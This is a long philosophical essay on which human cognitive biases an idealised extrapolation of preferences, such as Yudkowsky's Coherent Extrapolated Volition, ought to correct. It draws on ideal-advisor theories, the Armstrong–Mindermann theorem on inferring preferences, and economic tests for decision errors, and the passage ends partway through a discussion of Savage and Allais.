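# Which cognitive biases should idealised extrapolation correct?

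## Idealised extrapolation and what makes something a bias

Idealised extrapolation means working out what a person or group would want under improved conditions, such as fuller information and better reasoning. Several philosophers have used it to say what is good for a person, and one proposal in AI safety would make it the goal of a very powerful AI. Anyone who carries it out has to decide which human tendencies to remove as errors and which to keep as part of what people care about. Psychologists have compiled a long catalogue of "cognitive biases", but removing everything in it could remove values as well as mistakes. A few entries could be either, depending on the person.

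Suppose someone would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, a pattern found in surveys. She gives her money to an adviser and asks the adviser to serve her real wishes, even if they differ from her first answers. The adviser might reason that she cares about birds and failed to take in the numbers. If so, the adviser should spend much more on the larger rescue than she said. But perhaps she wants to contribute to wildlife at a price she can afford, and the number of birds isn't what matters to her. Then her answers are already right, and an adviser who "corrects" them is spending her money on a goal she doesn't have.

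### What a better-informed person would want

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. On the simplest view, a person does well to the extent that she gets what she actually prefers. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two cases against this view. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Someone else has no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, but he would love it. Both cases suggest looking at what people would want if they understood their options.

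Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes a person's actual preferences from their informed preferences, which rest on accurate information and considered judgement, and their ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Theories based on informed or ideal preferences impose at least two conditions, one on information and one on consistency. Consistency requires, for instance, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

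The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that he called cognitive psychotherapy, which Loeb (1995) quotes him as describing, roughly, as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Desires that would survive the test count as rational. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines a person A and an improved version, A+, who fully and vividly knows A's constitution and circumstances and makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were to find himself in A's position. The condition about A's position is needed because A+ already knows everything and so has no wish to learn more, whereas A might benefit from learning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make him worse, so Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink clear fluids.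 Rosati (1995) calls accounts of this family "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

David Lewis gave the idea its most general form in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), where the values are exactly the things people would tend to value if conditions were ideal. He lists "What conditions are 'ideal' for valuing?" among the questions the formula leaves open. Part of his answer, as Sobel reports it, draws on ordinary practice, in which people unsure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully and trust the desires they form that way.

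### Fred and the two boxes

The proposal from AI safety is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of that field. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) suggests that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want after a process of improvement. It introduces the idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

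Yudkowsky gives four ways to say what would go wrong if a helper handed over box A. Fred would be disappointed on opening it. He would predictably look back and wish he had chosen the other. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and picked A only because of a guess. And he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was. These tests can disagree in harder cases, but here they all favour box B because Fred's goal stays the same while a single belief changes, and that belief is false by a standard nobody disputes, since anyone can open the boxes. It makes no difference whether Fred wants the diamond for its own sake or means to sell it. Lonnie's case works the same way, since he wants his stomach to settle and is wrong about what will settle it.

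The full proposal has several clauses, three of which describe improvements to a single person. "Knew more" covers the boxes. "Thought faster" covers a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, that person would see and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, so here too the means improve while the goal stays the same.

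The clause "were more the people we wished we were" goes further. Fred has decided to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. An AI able to inspect Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve and made up the justification. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that he would be horrified at the plan if his hatred were turned down. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. This correction is justified because Fred already disowns the hatred and endorses the scruple, and it doesn't depend on a fact about Steve in the way the earlier correction depended on the diamond's location. If Fred didn't favour the scruple over the hatred, it would be equally justified to turn down the scruple, keep the hatred, and conclude that the improved Fred sees nothing wrong with the plan.

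The remaining clauses are mostly about groups, though one is about extrapolating as people themselves wish. People in the extrapolation "had grown up farther together", so that they influence one another as people do, and their wishes count where they converge and cohere. Wishes count for less when they are hard to predict or contradict themselves. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is today. The diamond is a short-distance case and the murder is a medium-distance one. He thinks humans helping a friend should keep to short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should defer to him, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. By that rule, a human adviser should explain the numbers to the bird donor and then do what she says. It is harder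 to decide what an extrapolation that goes beyond her present agreement should assume about her.

### When the tendency may belong to the goal

A final value is something a person cares about for its own sake. The donor's case raises a question about final values, which the diamond case does not. Her adviser can tell her both numbers again, along with the species, the costs and the likely effect on each population. If she then says she had no idea the second number was so much larger, and changes her answer, she was in Fred's position. But she may listen to all of it and give the same answer. The consistency condition won't help the adviser either, since a person who cares about making a contribution, and not about the count, can rank every option without contradicting herself.

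Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that this gap is general. Lonnie's advice is easy to derive because everybody takes for granted that health is good for Lonnie. Zhuang imagines another miserable traveller, David, who feels like turning on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Whether an idealised David would want him to go depends on whether music is good for David in itself. Zhuang considers three ways to settle this and finds none satisfactory. If observers can't know what the idealised David would choose, the account falls back on whatever David happens to think good, which is circular. If they work it out from his present tastes, value depends on the state of mind that the idealisation was meant to improve on, and they will miss people who would love music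 but have never heard any. If they use the idealised David's tastes, it is unclear why those should matter to a man who currently feels nothing for music.

Zhuang is criticising Railton's attempt to build value out of natural facts. On the first point, Railton can fairly reply that there can be a fact about what A+ would want even if nobody else is in a position to know it. But that reply doesn't much help an adviser, who needs to know what A+ would want. Railton also accepts that people may keep strange ends under full information. In a footnote to *Moral Realism*, he allows that some people might be put together so that "not-very-appetizing things" are essential to their flourishing, and he warns against wishful thinking about this. So an extrapolator can't assume that a tendency will disappear under full information merely because it looks unattractive from outside.

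Brandt gives the example of a Harvard professor who has an offer from Los Angeles. As Velleman (1988) describes the case in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the professor would already prefer the new post if he weren't "appalled by the thought of detaching himself from Harvard", and cognitive psychotherapy may well extinguish that feeling. One colleague would call the feeling an irrational attachment to the familiar, while another would call it loyalty. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes two readings of Brandt's test that bear on which colleague is right. On the "democratic" reading, any desire that survives the treatment, for whatever reason, counts as rational. Whether the professor's loyalty is rational then depends on how his feelings respond to repeated exposure to information, and a stubborn phobia might survive when a tender attachment doesn't. On the "elite" reading, a desire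 survives only because the person independently recognises that it is rational. This avoids the odd result, but someone must then know what makes a desire rational before the treatment can separate rational desires from irrational ones.

### What the word "bias" presupposes

Psychology labels some tendencies as biases, but that label can't settle which tendencies idealised extrapolation should correct. The philosopher Thomas Kelly's account in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) best explains why. On his view, as Johnson (2024) sets it out in *Varieties of Bias*, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, so there is no bias without a norm to depart from. A biased coin departs from the standard that fair coins set, and a biased referee departs from a norm of impartiality, though people think worse only of the referee. A mother who cheers only for her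 own daughter at a football match isn't biased in any way that matters, but she is if she does it while refereeing. Her affection is the same in both roles, but a different norm applies to her.

This also explains why disputes about bias can reach a deadlock. People who disagree about whether someone is biased often agree about what the person does but disagree about which norm applies, so each tends to think the other is biased.

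Against Kelly's account, *Bias*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and misapplies it equally to both teams. The referee departs from the rules systematically, yet seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly grants that similar cases, such as always mispronouncing a certain word, look like counterexamples, but replies that he is sharpening the concept for theoretical use, not recording every ordinary use. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, objects to the idea that "bias" has a separate, non-pejorative sense, and Kelly answered his critics in *In Defense of Bias* (2025). The referee case shows at most that departing from a norm isn't enough to make something a bias, not that one can charge a person with bias, as a fault, while staying neutral about norms.

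Johnson favours a different account, on which a bias is whatever tips a system towards one conclusion when the evidence fits several. The human visual system, for example, treats light as coming from above, and without some such assumption people could not see depth in a shaded picture. Biases in this sense can be good or bad, and Johnson accepts that telling them apart takes a further theory, whereas Kelly builds the evaluation into the meaning of the word. Psychologists have had a similar argument. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky treated many mental shortcuts as sources of systematic error, while Gerd Gigerenzer defended them as well adapted to complex environments.

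In practice people use "cognitive bias" for three different findings, and it is easy to slide between them. The donor can illustrate each.

- There may be a statistical pattern: across many people, the amount offered barely rises with the number of birds. Establishing this takes data, and it implies no fault in anyone.
- There may be a departure from a theory of rational choice, for instance a theory on which the value of a rescue grows in step with the number saved. This shows that the donor and the theory disagree. It leaves open which of them should give way.
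- There may be a failure by the donor's own standards. She believes that every bird matters equally, sees her two answers side by side, and wants to change them.

If an adviser finds a failure by her own standards, she has something close to what made Fred's case easy. If she has only the pattern, or only the clash with a theory, she still needs a reason to think that the norm has authority over her. The tendencies below have names containing words like "bias" and "insensitivity", but the names don't settle whether the norms have that authority.

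### Correction lists and four tendencies

A correction list is the set of human tendencies that an extrapolator removes before reading off what people want. Every extrapolation has one, even if it is empty, because leaving a tendency in place is also a choice. Clauses like "knew more" and "thought faster" don't name its entries. Two advisers could accept both clauses, study the same donor and give her opposite advice, because one of them has put her flat valuation on the list. Four tendencies make good test cases:

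- Scope insensitivity is valuing a benefit at nearly the same amount however many individuals it reaches. A man puts ten pounds in the tin for a homeless shelter and would have put in ten pounds whether it housed six people or six hundred.
- Status quo bias is a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the current one. A customer stays with the bank she joined as a student, though she would never pick it today if she were starting afresh.
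- Loss aversion is giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, where a reference point, often what the person has now, determines which outcomes count as losses. Someone who loses a £50 note broods over it for longer than he would have enjoyed finding one.
- In-group favouritism is giving more weight to members of one's own group than to outsiders. A shop owner with two equally good applicants hires the one from her home town.

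None of these descriptions gives enough information to tell an error from a value. The bank customer may never have compared the alternatives, or she may like dealing with people who have known her for twenty years, and her account statements would look the same either way.

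## Why behaviour alone cannot separate errors from values

In a case like the bank customer's, watching her make more kinds of choices can't by itself narrow the explanations to one, even for an observer who can already predict everything she will do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers people's goals from their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys it alongside dynamic discrete choice, a parallel tradition in economics. Both start by assuming that people act to maximise some expected reward, with a little randomness added. The methods do well where that is roughly true. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted drivers' route preferences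 to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But under this assumption, any systematic habit counts as a preference. The bird donor's first answers would therefore be treated as what she values, before anyone had checked whether they were mistakes.

Even a perfect chooser's behaviour leaves some ambiguity about her rewards, since doubling them all would not change her choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers a subtler case, in which a bonus for being in one situation cancels against the bonus she can expect in the next. Armstrong and Mindermann regard these older ambiguities as either harmless or resolvable by watching an optimal chooser in enough different environments. The ambiguity they identify is worse, because it comes from not knowing how well the person chooses.

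### Policies, rewards and planners

In their argument, a policy, π, gives the action a person takes in every situation she could meet. A reward function, R, rates how much she values each action in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all her reasoning, including her biases. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if p(R) = π, meaning that together they produce exactly what she does.

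Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that the observer knows how the world responds to each action. The observer also knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up, so watching her further would add nothing.

For any policy and any reward function, there is a theorem that some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove it, we can take an arbitrary reward function, such as one that values only the number of teaspoons in Belgium, and a planner that ignores its reward and always returns the policy a person actually follows. Together they reproduce that person's behaviour perfectly, and the planner would do the same with any other reward function. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, only planners that couldn't produce the person's policy from any reward.

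A wrong guess about a person's values can lead to large losses. Regret is the value lost by not acting in the best way. Using an earlier result about corrupted reward signals, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an assistant does for a person, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would give the assistant at least half the greatest possible regret. They describe the whole result as an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise.

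### Three accounts of one donor

The same problem arises with planners that people find quite believable, not only with contrived ones that ignore their input. Suppose the donor can give nothing, £50 or £500, and gives £50 whether the rescue would save 2,000 birds or 200,000.

| Her planner | Her reward | Predicted gift, small and large rescue | What would serve her in the large rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
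| Chooses perfectly | The satisfaction of giving, less the cost; highest at £50 | £50 and £50 | £50 |
| Pictures 2,000 birds whatever the number, then chooses well | Birds saved, less the cost; highest at £50 for the small rescue and £500 for the large one | £50 and £50 | £500 |
| Chooses whatever has the lowest reward | The satisfaction reward with its signs reversed; lowest at £50 | £50 and £50 | Anything but £50 |

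The reversed account is implausible, but nothing in her gifts counts against it. Asking her doesn't help, since speech is behaviour too, and a planner that always picks the worst option would also pick the wrong words. More detailed observations still allow different explanations. If she raises her gift to £500 when she sees the two rescues side by side, she may care about birds and notice numbers only when comparing them, or she may care about the satisfaction of giving and find it unsatisfying to look inconsistent. An experiment can make one explanation much more plausible, but only when combined with beliefs about what people tend to want.

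The choice between the accounts doesn't matter to a charity forecasting next year's income. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong distinguishes ascribing preferences to someone to predict her behaviour from doing so to satisfy her. The donor's adviser is trying to satisfy her, and for that purpose the accounts imply incompatible advice.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

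Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann expected readers to suggest doing the same here, and most of their paper is about why that fails. They measure how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

The argument begins with a lower limit. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward, which takes one short extra instruction. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann then build three pairs that come very close to this limit:

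- a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.

Each pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code and is useless to an adviser. With the zero reward, the donor wants nothing. With the greedy planner, she wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake, while with the last pair everything she does is a mistake.

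We can also reverse the reward in the pair that people would judge to be the right one, and make the planner reverse it back before using it. The behaviour stays the same, but the values are now the opposite. The program is only slightly longer, so a preference for simplicity barely separates a donor who wants the birds saved from one who wants them to drown.

These results assume that simplicity means description length and that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that operations like reversing a sign are short to write. They would fail in a language invented to abbreviate the right pair to a single character. Counting running time as well as length doesn't make the simplicity approach work, because the planner that ignores rewards is as fast as the policy, and the other two pairs remain a problem if the planner is allowed to read the code that computes the reward. Requiring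 the planner and reward to be about equally complex doesn't seem to help either, since other contrived pairs could divide the complexity between the two.

The weakest step is the claim that the right pair is more complex than the contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and argue for it informally. A pair that matched human judgement would have to specify how far each choice falls short of the best one. For anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, the pair would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each individual. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Much of the information in the pair would therefore have to come from whoever is judging, because it isn't in the behaviour.

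A critic can answer that the right pair might be long and still be the shortest program that produces the behaviour, if human choices really do come from goals passed through faulty reasoning. The formal results don't exclude this. The right pair would then be shorter than the contrived pairs and its own reversal, but only by a few lines of code, which is a small margin for deciding the direction of someone's values. The shortest program for what a brain does may also not contain a separate goal. The critic's point therefore weakens the conclusion about simplicity but doesn't affect the basic theorem.

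### Assumptions drawn from people's own judgements

People sort each other's errors from their values every day, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share premises they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these premises about what counts as an error or a value "normative assumptions". A normative assumption can separate two pairs that predict the same actions.

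In a series of online essays, Armstrong looked for suitable assumptions. In *Normative assumptions* he starts from regret. If the donor says "I should have given more", one could assume that she is right and class the small gift as a mistake. But not everything people say about their values can be trusted, because people lie and mislead themselves. A database of statements labelled true or false doesn't solve this, because people supply the labels. Armstrong would rather first train an AI to recognise the emotions and the stories about themselves that people consider important, and only then let it interpret what people say.

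The same essay describes what people call rationality as mostly logic plus a theory of what is irrelevant. Someone who prefers cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch hasn't contradicted himself, because everyone accepts that the time of day matters to appetite. He looks irrational only if his choice shifts for a reason that shouldn't matter. The donor's case is the reverse, because her gift stays the same when the number of birds changes. This is an error only if the number should matter to her.

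*Three anchorings* applies the idea to a single pattern, a price that changes when one detail of a sale changes. In the standard anchoring experiment, people consider the last two digits of their social security number and then name a price for some chocolates, and the digits influence the price. Almost everyone calls this a bias. In a second case, people offer less to a very rude chocolate seller than to an ordinarily polite one. Armstrong expects disagreement here, since rudeness doesn't alter the chocolate but might be a fair reason to pay less. In a third case, people will pay more for delicious chocolates than for disgusting ones, and nobody thinks that is a bias. The data have the same form each time, so the different verdicts must come from a shared view of which details are part of what a buyer wants.

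Armstrong offers his impression of what people would say rather than survey results, though it is hard to doubt him about the digits or the taste. Even the judgement about the digits rests on an assumption, since, as a reader commented under *Normative assumptions*, somebody who greatly enjoyed anchoring on numbers might gladly pay extra for it, as people do for other pleasures. The agreement is also least reliable in the cases where an extrapolator most needs it. Loyalty to a bank, or giving the same amount however many birds it would save, looks much more like the case of the rude seller than that of the random digits.

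When other people disagree, the person's picture of herself may help. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, another of Armstrong's essays, describes a hypothetical person who leaves the random number out when she predicts her own future valuations. One could take that self-model as the correct account of her values. The case for this is stronger if she arranges not to see the number whenever she knows about the effect. A donor who asks a friend to make her look at the bird counts before she gives would be showing similar resistance. But people's views of themselves also change. A commenter on the essay describes a philosopher who takes heroin and keeps changing his mind about whether it satisfies his real preferences. Armstrong replied that whether some drives are values or biases is "fundamentally indeterminate in principle", though he thinks good judgements are possible in practice.

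### Looking inside the chooser

The theorem treats a person as a table of situations and actions. One could object that a person also has a brain, and that anyone who knew the algorithm running in it could see what she was trying to do.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept part of this, and illustrate it with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. She calls, which fits both motives. In one version of her algorithm, she calculates from the cards that her chance of winning is above a half, and calls to win the money. In another, she judges from Bob's manner that she will probably lose, and calls to let him win. We could tell her motive from the algorithm, but not from the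 call alone.

It settles the matter only because the variables in the example have readable names, such as one for the probability of winning. A brain has no such labels, so somebody has to supply them. Suppose a scan of the donor showed that a mental picture of one oiled bird produces a feeling, that the feeling sets the size of the gift, and that the number of birds has no effect. Given modest assumptions about how goals work in brains, this discovery would rule out the reversed account and many contrived ones. But the feeling could be what she wants, or it could be a poor estimate of how much good she is doing. The scan would be the same in both cases, so her adviser would have to make another normative assumption about which component counts as the goal.

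### Recent work on imperfect choosers

Researchers have since found ways to learn a good deal about people who choose badly, but each method relies partly on an added assumption.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown odds and learns from the results as she perceives them. Suppose an option succeeds 80% of the time but she registers only half of the successes. She will behave exactly like a clear-sighted user whose option succeeds 40% of the time, and someone who sees only her actions can only guess which she is. Confirmation bias is easier to detect if the observer can intervene. If the observer makes a favoured option fail several times in a row, an unbiased user drops it, while a user who discounts bad news about her favourites tends to stay. The test can be made as accurate as one likes, given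 enough failures and a user who is confident enough at the start. It doesn't work on the user who misses half of her successes, because she sees failures correctly. In all these cases the user wants real successes by stipulation, so her errors are like Fred's error about the boxes.

Observers can infer more about a person's values from her behaviour if they make stronger assumptions about how she learns and chooses. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a person who is still learning what she likes. If an observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time, the observer can learn at most which action is best. To learn how much she values the alternatives, the observer can assume that she chooses better options exponentially more often and that her own estimates converge on the truth.

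Other models specify the possible flaws in advance. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains irrational choices by imperfect memory, and assumes a model of how memory fails. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) recovers a person's deliberate ranking from choices among two or three options, assuming that two mental systems act together in a specified way. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates both the preferences and the flaws of language models playing games about shared resources. The flaws include discounting the future, planning only one step ahead, repeating earlier moves and occasional lapses. Accounting for these flaws improved predictions of unseen choices, and models fitted to one game kept some predictive value in others.

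That is good evidence that the whole model captures something stable, but it can't show that the line between preference and flaw is in the right place, because a different line could yield the same predictions. Using a fixed list of flaws means choosing what to correct before seeing the data. The list that Abels and colleagues use doesn't include insensitivity to numbers, so a model fitted with it would probably treat a donor who has that flaw as not caring how many birds she saves.

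Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, test whether researchers can reduce the mismatch by influencing people to express preferences in the form that the learning algorithm assumes. This may make the algorithm more accurate, but an extrapolator who used it to settle a disputed bias would be teaching people to give the answer the algorithm already assumes.

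In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the most general proposal, which is to treat apparent biases as sensible uses of limited time and attention. This approach is called resource rationality. Habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. They think this approach may avoid the problem that defeats simplicity. They acknowledge that its appeal is partly normative, since it tries to make sense of people as rational creatures and gives more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer. It would count heavily against the explanation that a donor always picks what she values least. But it is compatible both with a donor who wants the satisfaction of giving, and so makes no error, and with one who cares about birds but may be saving herself the effort of thinking about large numbers. Her adviser therefore still doesn't know whether to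 send £50 or £500.

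## Tests for calling a tendency an error

The donor's adviser can't avoid making a normative assumption, but some assumptions are easier to defend than others. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have used at least five grounds for calling a tendency an error. The tendency may rest on a false belief or produce inconsistent choices. The person may disown it on reflection. It may resemble a plain mistake that people make in a similar task, or have an unreliable origin. Each ground is sensible in some cases, but in others applying it would remove something that people have good reason to keep.

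It is worse for a test to remove a value than to miss some errors. One reason, given by Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, is that an analyst can combine several tests, so one may catch an error that another misses. But adding more tests won't bring back a value that one test has wrongly marked as an error.

### Three ways a decision can fail

Bernheim and colleagues, economists who study when a policy could improve on people's own choices, call a choice improvable if a planner would choose differently for the person. The planner has the same information as the chooser, but knows fully what she wants and can always find the best option. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut can be worth taking. Someone who picks a savings account in five minutes may be right not to spend a week on it, even though a tireless helper could find her a better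 one. An idealised extrapolation is meant to be such a helper, so it should look for improvable choices.

In their model, a person picks an action x from the set X of actions open to her. F(x) gives the probabilities of the various consequences if she picks x, and u scores those probabilities by what she cares about. Her best choice is the action that makes u(F(x)) as large as possible. She can go wrong in three ways:

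- She misunderstands her options. She thinks that the available actions are Z, not X, or that the probabilities are G, not F. Fred makes this error when he asks for box A.
- She pursues the wrong objective, so she maximises some other score, v, in place of u.
- She fails to optimise. She knows her options and her objective but doesn't find the best action, or doesn't choose it.

Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove the second kind of failure. Their example is the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to health. The evidence we might offer for this claim would instead show that people misunderstand their options. It might show that they never think about their health although they care about it, that they have false beliefs about the risks, or that they don't realise how those risks affect the length and quality of their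 lives. If someone knows every consequence and still thinks the drinks are worth it, we can't prove her wrong by citing consequences she has already taken into account.

The same is true of the donor once she knows both numbers and what each rescue would do. The only remaining objection is that she gives too little weight to the number of birds, and no further fact about birds could establish that. Many disputes about the correction list are of this kind. The argument doesn't rule out evidence about the person herself, such as Fred's rejection of hatred as a reason to kill Steve. But that is evidence that his objective is wrong only if his disapproval has authority over his hatred.

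### False beliefs

If a tendency depends on a false belief and would disappear once the person learned the truth, we can call it an error without criticising anything she cares about. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who doesn't know that the mince pie in a cafeteria contains no meat, so she chooses a sweet snack she likes less. Her choice is a poor guide to what she wants, and telling her the recipe would help her by her own standards.

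The test must require that the tendency would disappear if the false belief were corrected. Correcting Fred's made-up reason for killing Steve, for example, would leave his hatred unchanged. Many tendencies also involve no false belief. The philosopher Jacob Nebel has argued that a preference for the status quo can survive full information.

The test can also give the wrong answer when people value the belief itself. Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, review experiments on how people judge one another's beliefs. In one, participants read about a newly married man whose evidence suggested a 70% chance of divorce. They agreed that a high chance fitted his evidence better but judged him more justified in believing that the chance was zero. In another, participants thought that someone whose spouse was terminally ill ought to be more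 hopeful than the doctor's information warranted. Participants recommended more optimism when they thought it would help someone or show loyalty.

Suppose an extrapolator gives the husband accurate figures and then infers his wishes. It might conclude that he wants to keep his money separate in case the marriage fails. His actual refusal to do so would then be an error under the test, but he may see the refusal as part of being married.

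These participants were judging fictional strangers, and someone can approve of a belief without wanting an adviser to act on it. Participants also approved partly because of the belief's effects. They wanted people to be realistic while deciding whether to start a business but overconfident once they had started one, presumably to keep them motivated. An extrapolator could respect that pattern by planning with accurate figures and leaving the owner's confidence alone. That compromise works less well for the husband if he thinks loyalty includes not planning for a divorce.

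### Inconsistent choices

On another view, a tendency is an error if it leads someone to make inconsistent choices. Suppose a shopper would pay £1 to swap tea for coffee, another £1 to swap the coffee for cocoa, and another £1 to swap the cocoa for tea. After three trades he has his tea back and is £3 poorer, so he has wasted his money whichever drink he really prefers.

But we can't tell from the circle which of his three preferences to drop. Reversing any one of them would break it, and each reversal makes a different drink his favourite. In general, an inconsistency shows that something has to change, but not what. The donor has the same problem if she believes that every bird matters equally and that her gift should grow in step with the number saved. The larger rescue saves 100 times as many birds, so she could keep her £50 for the smaller one and raise the other gift to £5,000, or keep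 £50 for the larger one and cut the other gift to 50p. She could also keep both gifts at £50 and give up her belief about the birds. Any of these changes would make her consistent, although the total she gives could differ by thousands of pounds.

The test may also find a fault where there isn't one, because it depends on the analyst's description of the options. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, give an example with two lotteries that depend on the same random draw:

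| Chance of this result | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. The first also offers a 42% chance of €9, while the second offers only a 38% chance of €9, so the first is slightly better. First-order stochastic dominance, a basic rule of rational choice, therefore requires people to take the first. But anyone who does has a 20% chance of getting nothing and knowing that the second would have paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid that regret has a reason to take the second. In an earlier experiment with payoffs a third as large, 42% of 90 people chose the second lottery. Theorists disagree about whether avoiding regret is rational, but an analyst who describes the lotteries only by their chances and prizes has assumed that regret doesn't matter.

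### The perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Economists often explain inconsistent choices by saying that people have consistent preferences, but psychological biases distort how they act on them. If so, we could identify those preferences by removing the effects of the biases. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued against this idea in 2016, and Sugden developed the criticism in a later book. According to Thoma, they object that the idea treats each person as an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

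In an example Sugden discusses, a cafeteria customer takes the cake when it is at the front of the counter, and the fruit when the fruit is at the front. Hardly anyone cares about the position of food for its own sake, so one of these choices seems to be a mistake that a better reasoner would avoid. Sugden gives the name SuperReasoner to an imagined version of the customer with complete information, perfect reasoning and a strong will. The question is whether SuperReasoner would choose the same food wherever it stood.

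The idealised customer might still be influenced by the display. His reasoning has to start from something, and it starts from the customer's own desires. Suppose seeing the cake first makes him want cake more. He can know this about himself, know all the facts about sugar, make no error of logic, and still not know whether to act on the desire he has when the cake is in front or the one he has when the fruit is. He could decide to ignore the display, but he could equally just eat what he feels like eating. His choice would then still depend on the display, and there would be no mistake to correct.

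Thoma thinks the criticism defeats some versions of the idea. If the hidden preferences are supposed to be real states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which isn't plausible in every case. If they are only what the person would prefer in better conditions, they may have little to do with what the person cares about now. Thoma instead starts from the person's present concerns, such as wanting food that is sweet or healthy, and asks where good reasoning would lead without changing her fundamental concerns. This need not produce a complete ranking of the options.

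On this basis she defends a method by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. The analyst first discards only the choices that are clearly mistaken, such as the vegetarian's. The analyst then counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when the first is available. A customer who never takes liquorice, wherever it is displayed, is better off with any other snack. But if the customer switches between chocolate and bananas depending on the display, the analyst leaves open which is better for her. Sugden would go further and not rank the options at all. He counts people as better off when they have more to choose from.

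Bernheim and Rangel's method avoids inventing a preference, but it gives less advice, and someone still has to arrange the counter. Suppose the donor would give £50 for the large rescue when she sees it alone, and £500 when she sees it beside the small one. Unless her adviser can show that she misunderstood something in one setting, the method rules out neither amount. The adviser could also ask her which amount she stands by.

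### What people do when they see the conflict

Another ground for correcting a tendency is that the person disowns it once she understands it. The classic case is Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped found the modern theory of rational choice. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave him some choices between imaginary gambles, and Savage's answers broke one of his own rules.

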